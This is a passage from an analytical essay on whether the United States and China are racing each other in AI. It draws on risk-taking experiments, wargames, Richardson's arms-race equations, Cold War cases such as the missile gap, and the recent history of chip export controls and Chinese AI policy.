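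The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Position also partly reflects temperament, because people who like Unsafe moves get ahead by making them. The experiment gives fair evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but only slight evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

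To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model population whose members follow one of four rules and tend to switch to rules that earn more. Two rules are to always play Safe and to always play Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move, but one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When earnings strongly influence which rules spread, players who always play Unsafe do best under the 10 percent ceiling, copiers who open with Unsafe do best under the 60 percent ceiling, and copiers who open with Safe do best under the 90 percent ceiling. In this model, a large enough personal risk could therefore move a population of copiers toward caution.

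However, the settings that best match the volunteers make the outcomes close to random. When two rules are compared, the one that earned £1 more would win only 62 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a coin toss. None of the four rules takes account of who is ahead, so the model can't be used to test the fear of falling behind.

### Playing at governments

Simulation games are much less controlled than experiments, but they offer richer choices and often have better-informed players. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024) reviewed 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. Races destabilized the simulated world, and teams negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them hold. No team delayed a deployment because of safety concerns.

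That last finding is striking but should be discounted somewhat, because it rests on what the facilitators observed and remembered. Some of them had helped design the game, which is meant to acquaint people with the dangers of AI competition. Players also know that a fictional accident will hurt nobody, while a long delay makes the game dull.

RAND runs shorter exercises about crises involving AGI, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in all, or about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one of the scenarios, Two Moonshots. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would require bypassing the government's normal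 procedures. Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. These differences fit the models, in which a state's incentive to hurry depends on what it believes it would gain by winning.

In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran crisis games with experienced national security players and randomly varied how advanced the opponent's AI was. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found no observable effect on the players' strategy. This is stronger evidence than most games provide, because randomization rules out many other explanations. But the players were managing a crisis with the forces they had, not deciding how fast to build new systems. A government might well stay calm in a crisis and still double its research budget the following year.

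Games can also show how one side misreads the other. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This is a small-scale example of the spiral model, and it occurred even though both teams knew that nobody would die.

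In September 2026, League and Dawson warned in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense, that wargames are weak evidence for general claims because designers run them only a few times, many things vary at once, and players bring their own biases. Another article in the magazine defends wargames, arguing that how and why players reach a decision matter as much as the decision itself. On this view, the most useful result from RAND is the players' reasoning about first-mover advantage, while the number of teams that chose to race would mean little.

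### What the public makes of an arms race

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed about 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results the following year. One chapter of their report, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes an experiment on messages about an AI arms race. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short articles:

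- a White House security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for using AI for the good of all humanity.

Respondents then judged the statement that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. They also judged the statement that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

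On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. The two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), and 29 percent of those who favored cooperation also favored more military investment. The call to stay ahead of China hardly changed opinion. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to the report. Hawking's warning about the same danger had no clear effect.

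This result does not show that talk of a rival's progress fails to make the public want to race, because even the comparison group had just read that a race was under way. The experiment measures only what an extra argument adds, not how people react when they first hear of a race, and a single short article adds little. Zhang and Dafoe also found that Americans underestimated both countries' AI research but leaned toward seeing China's as better. Of the respondents asked about China, 52 percent rated its AI research above average or best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those asked about the United States. A rival that only seems to be ahead can also create pressure, but respondents were open to cooperating with China.

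### From volunteers to ministers

Experiments on volunteers are still some evidence of how presidents would behave. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary people, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. If people with only £2 at stake tend to match a stranger's risk-taking, officials may well do the same.

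The experiments differ from real arms races more in their setting than in the people involved. A government makes decisions through ministries, budgets and intelligence agencies, and may learn of a rival's move months late or never, whereas the volunteers saw every move immediately. Officials also answer for accidents that kill their own citizens, which could make them more careful than volunteers risking small sums. But no general, contractor or opposition party was urging the volunteers to hurry. Since these differences have opposing effects, nobody can apply a rate measured in the laboratory to Washington or Beijing.

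### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe arms races with two equations, which he set out most fully in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960). Let x and y be the stocks of arms of countries A and B:

change in x per year = ky − ax + g

change in y per year = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The constants g and h stand for everything else that makes a country arm, such as grievances or ambition. They can be negative if goodwill outweighs these motives.

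Suppose k and l are 0.3, a and b are 0.5, and g and h are 10. Both countries can then stay at 50 forever, because 0.3 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 0. Then a more ambitious government takes office in A, and g rises to 18. The table shows the next five years, alongside a case in which both countries react twice as strongly.

| Year | A, reaction 0.3 | B, reaction 0.3 | A, reaction 0.6 | B, reaction 0.6 |
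|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 58 | 50 | 73 | 65 |
| 2 | 62 | 52 | 94 | 86 |
| 3 | 65 | 55 | 117 | 109 |
| 4 | 67 | 57 | 142 | 135 |
| 5 | 68 | 58 | 170 | 162 |
| Long run | 75 | 65 | no limit | no limit |

With the weaker reactions, the race settles. B's ambitions never changed, so all 15 of its extra units are a response to A. If B had stayed at 50, A would have stopped at 66. So 9 of A's 25 extra units are a response to a build-up that A itself set off, and A's officials could cite B's growing arsenal as the reason for them. The race never settles if kl, the product of the two reactions, is greater than ab, the product of the two brakes, as it is with the stronger reactions.

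Arms bring in little money, while AI can earn a great deal, so expense may well slow an AI race less than it slowed the arms races Richardson had in mind.

Richardson fitted his theory to the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War, and the yearly increases fell almost exactly on a straight line. But there were only four yearly increases, and many theories can fit four points.

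In *Military Expenditure: Threats, Aid, and Arms Races* (2002), the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler studied countries around the world from 1960 to 1999 and found that governments spend more on their militaries when their neighbors do. They estimated that if one country raises its spending for reasons of its own, the initial increase more than doubles by the time it and its neighbor have finished reacting to each other.

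This is the best evidence here that reactions between states are common and large. But neighbors often face the same dangers and may raise their budgets together without reacting to each other. Statistical methods can reduce that problem but rarely remove it. The estimate is also an average over many pairs of neighbors, most of them far poorer and weaker than the United States and China.

### Were the superpowers racing each other?

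Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, made the best-known political statement of the theory in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that whatever the two superpowers intended, a nuclear build-up by one would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He gave the example of his own decisions in 1961, when he had no reliable knowledge of Soviet plans and so prepared for a large Soviet force that did not appear on the expected schedule. With better information, he said, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. By the time he spoke, the Soviet Union was responding to that arsenal.

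In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter used the Pentagon's own forecasts to test whether fear drove the arms race. If it did, American officials should have kept overestimating Soviet forces and building to match. He found that from 1962 onward they had usually predicted too few Soviet missiles, and even their highest estimates were often too low. Soviet forces grew quickly while American spending on strategic forces fell in real terms, which is hard to describe as a race.

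Wohlstetter's evidence refutes the claim that each side always exaggerates the other's strength and builds to match, but it is weaker evidence against the general idea that states react to each other. The forecasts he studied begin just after the great overestimates of the late 1950s. A reaction can take ten years from decision to deployment, so Soviet missiles of the late 1960s could have been a response to American ones ordered in 1961. From 1970, the United States also put several warheads on some of its missiles, which increased the threat to the Soviet Union without adding missiles.

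A third explanation is that states arm for domestic political reasons and use the rival mostly as an excuse. For example, after arguing in his speech that a large missile defense would only provoke the Soviet Union, McNamara announced a small one, supposedly aimed at China. Morton Halperin, who worked at the Pentagon at the time, later described the pressures on President Johnson in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972). The military chiefs and senior members of Congress wanted a defense system, and Johnson faced an election in which Republicans could accuse him of leaving the country unprotected.

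These explanations can all be partly true. A Soviet threat helped Americans who wanted more weapons anyway make their case, and their success gave Soviet generals the same argument at home. The explanations differ on what would have happened if one side had held back. If domestic politics was the main cause, restraint by the rival would have changed little. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, suspected something like this of the Soviet Union and told Congress in 1979 that it kept building weapons whether America built or cut.

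### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to North America. The following month, a committee of outside experts told President Eisenhower that the United States was in danger and needed to spend tens of billions of dollars more on missiles and shelters. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. Politicians and journalists called the expected American shortfall the missile gap.

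Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. His spy flights had found no sign of a large Soviet deployment, though they covered only part of the country, and he could not tell the public about them. He resisted much of what the experts wanted, but he still sped up the missile programs, and in 1958 the government founded both NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably at the low end of that range or below it.

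In this case, the pressure to race came from a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged belief in that lead by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He meant to hide Soviet weakness, but the boast persuaded the United States, a richer country, to build missiles faster.

But the correction did not stop the build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) traces these numbers largely to bargaining among the White House, the Air Force and Congress. Fear of the Soviet Union had started the programs, but by the time that fear proved unfounded, the programs had their own supporters. A country that speeds up because of a false alarm may therefore not slow down when it learns the truth.

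The Soviet Union now faced a real missile gap. It built more than a thousand intercontinental missiles during the rest of the decade and overtook the United States in that category around 1970. McNamara's account fits this sequence well, although Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want parity with the United States.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union responded by expanding its program, whereas in Richardson's equations B should arm less when A disarms. It set up a network of ostensibly civilian institutes and factories, known as Biopreparat, and used genetic engineering, then a new technique,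 to develop more dangerous strains. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history, the program came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

The Soviet biological weapons program grew after the American one ended, in breach of a treaty that the Soviet government had helped to write. This closely fits the view that restraint only invites a rival to push ahead, but it doesn't show that the Soviet program grew because the American one ended. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s, leading Soviet biologists, worried that their field had fallen behind the West, argued that genetics had military uses, and a secret weapons program brought them money and equipment. Like the earlier explanation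 involving the Air Force, this one attributes the buildup to domestic interests, in this case those of scientists.

Many Soviet officials also appear to have believed that the Americans were cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, reported in 2000 that American double agents had fed Moscow false information about a secret American biological weapons program. Moscow could not see that the United States was in fact holding back, and if Soviet leaders believed the false information, they were still reacting to a rival, but to a program that did not exist.

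The case therefore shows that giving up a weapon does not reliably make a rival give it up too, but it is much weaker evidence on whether an American program would have kept the Soviet one smaller. The United States could also tolerate being wrong, because its nuclear forces would have deterred a biological attack. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would have no such protection.

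Soviet secrecy also kept Western governments from learning the program's real scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. They had suspected a violation before then, especially after Sverdlovsk. The United States did not restart its own offensive program in the meantime, but it did not know how much the Soviet Union was building, so its restraint is poor evidence that it could have resisted the pressure to race.

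## Have the United States and China sped up because of each other?

Historians of the missile race can read files from both sides, but nobody can do that yet for AI. Dates, budgets and published plans still allow two rough tests. If a government committed itself to a project before its rival moved, the rival's move can't be the cause. If the project carries on unchanged after the rival eases off, something else is probably keeping it going. Both tests can mislead, since governments anticipate each other's moves and large programs take years to change course. By these tests, the United States and China appear to have reacted strongly to each other in trade and chip supply, and much less in the development of frontier AI itself.

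### Cutting off the chips

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Its stated aim was to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programs and military supercomputers. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some of those involved also believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance.

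The department then kept extending the rules. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed the H800 to stay within the first limits, but a year after setting them the department banned that chip too. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the 2023 changes as closing loopholes in the first rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

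China answered quickly, mostly with export controls of its own. On December 2, 2024, Washington restricted 140 more companies, most of them Chinese. The next day Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the chip rules, extended those rules to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, and within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures. The U.S. suspension is set to last until November 9, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

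The timing leaves little doubt that one side's move caused the other's. But these were moves in a trade dispute, and they gave neither country a better AI model. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the pattern a snowball effect and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

### China's drive to make its own chips

China had been trying to end its dependence on foreign chips long before October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the chip industry with about 139 billion yuan. In 2016 Xi Jinping called foreign control of core technology the country's greatest hidden danger. A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan, and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion.

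The controls might account for about 44 billion yuan of the third fund, or about an eighth of the total. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first, and if the third had grown at the same rate, it would have held about 300 billion yuan. This estimate is crude and probably low. Washington had cut off the Chinese company ZTE from American parts in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019, months before the second fund, so the second fund's growth already includes some reaction to the United States. The funds are also only one part of what China spends on chips.

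The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Most Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them, and had little reason to struggle with weaker domestic chips while they could buy better ones. Once the United States cut off their access to the best foreign chips, Huawei could sell these companies its own.

The US reversals on chip exports in 2025 are a partial test of whether China would have pursued self-reliance without export controls. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed them again. If the controls were the main reason for China's drive, it should then have slowed. Instead, Beijing summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips had hidden features that could track them or shut them down. Nvidia denied that they did. A University of Technology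 Sydney commentary, UTS (2025), argued that the signal Beijing sent mattered more than whether the charge was true, and predicted procurement bans and a harder push for self-sufficiency. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told data centers with state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

Chinese officials may have concluded from the controls that a supplier that has cut off its customers once can do so again, and a few months of renewed sales could not change that. This seems at least as likely as the explanation that China wanted its own chips all along and used the controls as an excuse. Governments worry more about depending on a foreign supplier when they are more likely to lose it, and Washington had just reversed its policy twice in four months.

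### Did the controls speed up Chinese AI?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Supporters of U.S. export controls quote this as proof that the controls work, as Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund did in a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand.

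The American chip controls may also have sped up research into efficient training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800 chips. Nvidia had slowed the connections between these chips to comply with the controls, and DeepSeek's engineers reorganized the training so that the chips spent less time waiting for one another. But a company with better methods could have done still more with better chips.

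Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises technology companies on China, is more critical of the controls. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he says he thinks they have failed, and that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and once a leading advocate of competing with China, now more or less admits that they accelerated Chinese progress. Triolo's strongest evidence is Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. He concedes that the controls make it harder for Chinese companies to get large amounts of computing power, but expects domestic supply to ease this over time.

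DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips already handle a substantial share of the live traffic for one of its models. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use. China also remains far behind the United States in computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

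So the controls probably sped up China's chip industry while slowing its frontier AI. If Huawei catches up, its chips will eventually undo that slowdown, and the controls will have given the United States a temporary lead but left it with a stronger, more independent rival.

### Why Washington loosened the rules and tightened them again

American policy toward China's chip supply has changed direction several times, and China's progress explains only some of those changes. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added the change to the regulations, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

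Sullivan called the decision "nuts". But David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, also appealed to the race. He argued that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* traces the disagreement to how soon superintelligence will arrive. If it is near, every chip sold to a rival could give away the lead. If it is distant, strict controls mostly shut American companies out of their largest foreign market. The article favored the second view because AI progress seemed to have plateaued, a premise that is now out of date.

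Two administrations thus used the same rival to justify opposite policies, which makes it harder to argue that the rival's conduct determined either policy. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently been racing. The government could also have been racing toward a different goal, but Nvidia's lost sales are a simpler explanation for the loosening.

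On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

- Chip exporters need a license if they know that a data center, anywhere in the world, will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The threshold equals roughly 760 H200 chips.
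- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, with an exception for many American-owned customers.
- The rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had already stopped enforcing.

The first change closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad over the internet when they could not buy them. Chinese demand for computing power therefore explains the rule's content better than its timing. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), linked the rule to the scandal surrounding Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN, adds that the scandal involved an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. American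 agencies had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Cabinet members also disagreed over chip sales.

Officials in Beijing apparently see it much the same way. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), said they think divisions inside the administration helped drive the new curbs, so they want to preserve Xi's relationship with Trump. But China's Commerce Ministry still threatened countermeasures, so a move with domestic causes can put as much pressure on a rival as one aimed at it.

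### China as a reason for American programs

American alarm about Chinese AI dates largely from July 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Within two years, American executives and defense officials were citing China's ambitions in testimony and speeches. In 2021 a national commission led by Schmidt called for much more federal research money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

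Yet the 2017 plan was partly a reaction. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at Go, a game with deep roots in China. That October the Obama administration published its own plans for AI research. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". Each government can therefore argue that the other moved first, the Americans by citing a Chinese plan to lead the world, and the Chinese by citing American technology or American attempts to deny it to them.

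China would probably have produced a plan like this anyway. It had published industrial plans for chips and robots, its workforce was shrinking, and machine learning was improving quickly everywhere. AlphaGo and the American reports most plausibly changed the plan's date and level of ambition.

The largest shock in the other direction came on January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had said the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research or the chips. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

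R1 was less of a surprise than the market's reaction suggested. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a later analysis which found that simply extrapolating existing trends could have predicted R1's performance. Investors also sold Nvidia's shares because they believed good AI would need fewer chips, which pointed away from a faster race, at least in spending.

Competition with China helped to promote the Stargate data center venture, but there is little sign that it caused the project. OpenAI and its partners announced the venture, worth up to $500 billion, at the White House on January 21, 2025, one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Trump mentioned China as a competitor, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats the venture as an example of infrastructure that its backers justify by the need to stay competitive. But the press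 had reported plans for a $100 billion computer called Stargate in March 2024, and builders were at work on the first site, in Texas, before R1 existed. OpenAI wanted the computing power to serve its customers and stay ahead of Google and Anthropic.

The most direct evidence that R1 sped anyone up is a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that the company would "pull up some releases" in response. OpenAI released its o3-mini model four days later, but in December it had already promised that model for the end of January. Microsoft and Meta kept to large spending plans that they had announced before the market panic. If R1 brought other releases forward, it was probably by a few weeks.

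In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which would combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for research with AI. The order describes a race for global technology dominance and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but it provided no new money. The department had proposed a similar program in 2024, and its laboratories had been asking for one for years. Rivalry with China was part of the earlier pitch too, so it may have helped to get the idea approved, though scientists usually want faster computers whether or not there is a foreign rival.

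R1 most clearly affected American policy on exports. Chinese companies rushed to order H20 chips to run DeepSeek's models, and in April 2025 the United States blocked the sales. Several analysts had argued that R1 was a reason to slow China down with export controls rather than speed up America. In the formal models' terms, the United States tried to protect its lead by lowering its rival's capability.

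### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese policy documents mostly emphasize widespread use of AI, whereas most of the American case for haste assumes that China has the same goal as the United States. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, health care and government, with a target of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and its model is Internet+, a 2015 program to bring businesses online. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research center CERRE, likewise describes Chinese policy as broadening its focus from developing AI to spreading it through the economy.

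China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" toward it. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a machine that surpasses people. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

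Spending shows a similar pattern. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year. In February 2025, Alibaba, among China's largest investors in AI, promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and it has since said it will spend more. Transformer finds no concerted attempt by Beijing to concentrate the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

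Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke made the strongest version of this case in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. They argued that the race to AGI was real but was between American companies.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said that they are pursuing AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence that can improve itself. Self-improving AI has since become a common theme. Leading Chinese researchers discussed it at a meeting called AGI-Next in Beijing in January 2026, and in March the Shanghai company MiniMax said its M2.7 model had taken part in its own development.

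These statements are evidence of ambition, but technology companies in both Beijing and San Francisco also talk this way to attract staff and investors. At the same January meeting, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less. He explained that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of computing power to next-generation research, while Chinese ones used most of theirs to serve customers.

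People who contrast American racing with Chinese restraint tend to compare the ambitions of American companies with the plans of the Chinese government, which holds the two countries to different standards. Judged only by its government's statements, the United States was not plainly racing to superintelligence in 2025 either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Both countries are racing if judged by what their companies say, but American companies can spend many times as much on the attempt, and China's government has not made up the difference for Chinese companies.

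China could also be hiding its intentions, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". But a secret program on the American scale would need chips that China is visibly short of. The evidence fits a government that competes hard in chips and applications but has left pursuing superintelligence mostly to companies that cannot yet afford it. That could change quickly if one of those companies persuaded the leadership that superintelligence was within reach.

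### Who built the race story?

*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. A Transformer article by one of the paper's co-authors describes many of the cases. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. In its advice on the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to it.

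Defense contractors used the argument too. Scale AI, a data company, won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. Alexandr Wang, then its head, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant government spending, but private investment in AI in 2023 was about $67 billion in the United States and less than $8 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

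Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the two countries compete in AI, but he considers it a fiction that both are racing for the same decisive advantage.

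A real threat can also be useful to lobbyists. American arms makers profited from the imaginary missile gap, and could just as well have profited from the real Soviet buildup that followed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) argues that China takes American technology through theft and forced partnerships, has talent and political will, invests for the long term, and lacks only the best chips, and that American economic and military dominance would disappear if China gained a decisive advantage in AI. Many in Washington find this case convincing. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) has no doubt that the superpowers are racing. He describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two countries.

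This reply is right that a claim about China is not false just because OpenAI gained from it. But lobbying can spread a claim that has little evidence behind it, which is a reason to check it. No support has emerged since for the claim that China had an AGI Manhattan Project in 2017. The broader claim that China is a capable rival whose government wants to lead in AI is well supported.

American companies did much to make the race story popular, but *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes it largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security and ideological competition. The companies also disagreed about the chip controls. Nvidia, which had more to lose from them than any other American company, opposed them, while Anthropic supported them. Several of the officials and researchers who promoted the controls had come from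 institutes concerned with catastrophic risk. The foundation that financed some of those institutes is also Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses. Nobody has shown that Washington would have been relaxed about Chinese AI if companies had not promoted the race story.

### How a false belief starts a real race

The stag hunt from the formal models shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race. In that game, a state that holds back gets 3 points if its rival also holds back and −1 if the rival races. A state that races gets 2 and 0. If p is the probability that the rival will race, then:

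expected payoff from holding back = 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p

expected payoff from racing = 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

Racing and holding back have equal expected payoffs when p, the chance that the rival will race, is one half. A government that puts p at 40 percent expects 1.4 points from holding back and 1.2 from racing, so it holds back. If lobbyists, a bad intelligence report or an alarming headline raise its estimate to 60 percent, racing is worth 0.8 and holding back only 0.6, so it races, although its rival has done nothing new. The rival sees real data centers and spending, raises its own estimate, and races too, which seems to confirm the first government's estimate.

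By that stage, nobody can tell from the rival's actions that the belief was once false, because acting on it has made it true. Evidence from before the first move is therefore very valuable. If Beijing launched a superintelligence project in 2027, American officials would call it confirmation, and critics would call it the result of American threats. Only a record of what Beijing was planning in 2025 and 2026 could help settle the argument.

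The atomic bomb is the standard example. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed its lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the Soviet bomb program an urgent priority, which started the nuclear race that the United States had wrongly believed was already under way.

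Triolo thinks the spiral that Rendall and colleagues fear has already begun with AI. So far the evidence for this is thin. Chinese officials know what Americans say about decisive advantage, but the cautious wording of the Five-Year Plan suggests that the Chinese government does not believe it.

The table covers the main moves on both sides.

| Move | Stated reason | Likely domestic reason | Evidence that the rival caused it |
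|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, 2017 | Lead the world in AI by 2030 | Growth, a shrinking workforce | Moderate for its timing and ambition, weak for its existence |
| US chip controls, 2022–24 | Deny China military uses of AI | Pressure in Congress to be firm with China | Strong |
| China's mineral export ban, 2024 | National security | Little apparent | Very strong: it came one day after new US controls |
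| China's third chip fund, 2024 | Self-reliance | Industrial policy dating from 2014 | Strong for added urgency, weak for most of the money |
| Stargate, January 2025 | American leadership in AI | Demand for computing power, rivalry between US companies | Weak: the plans predate R1 |
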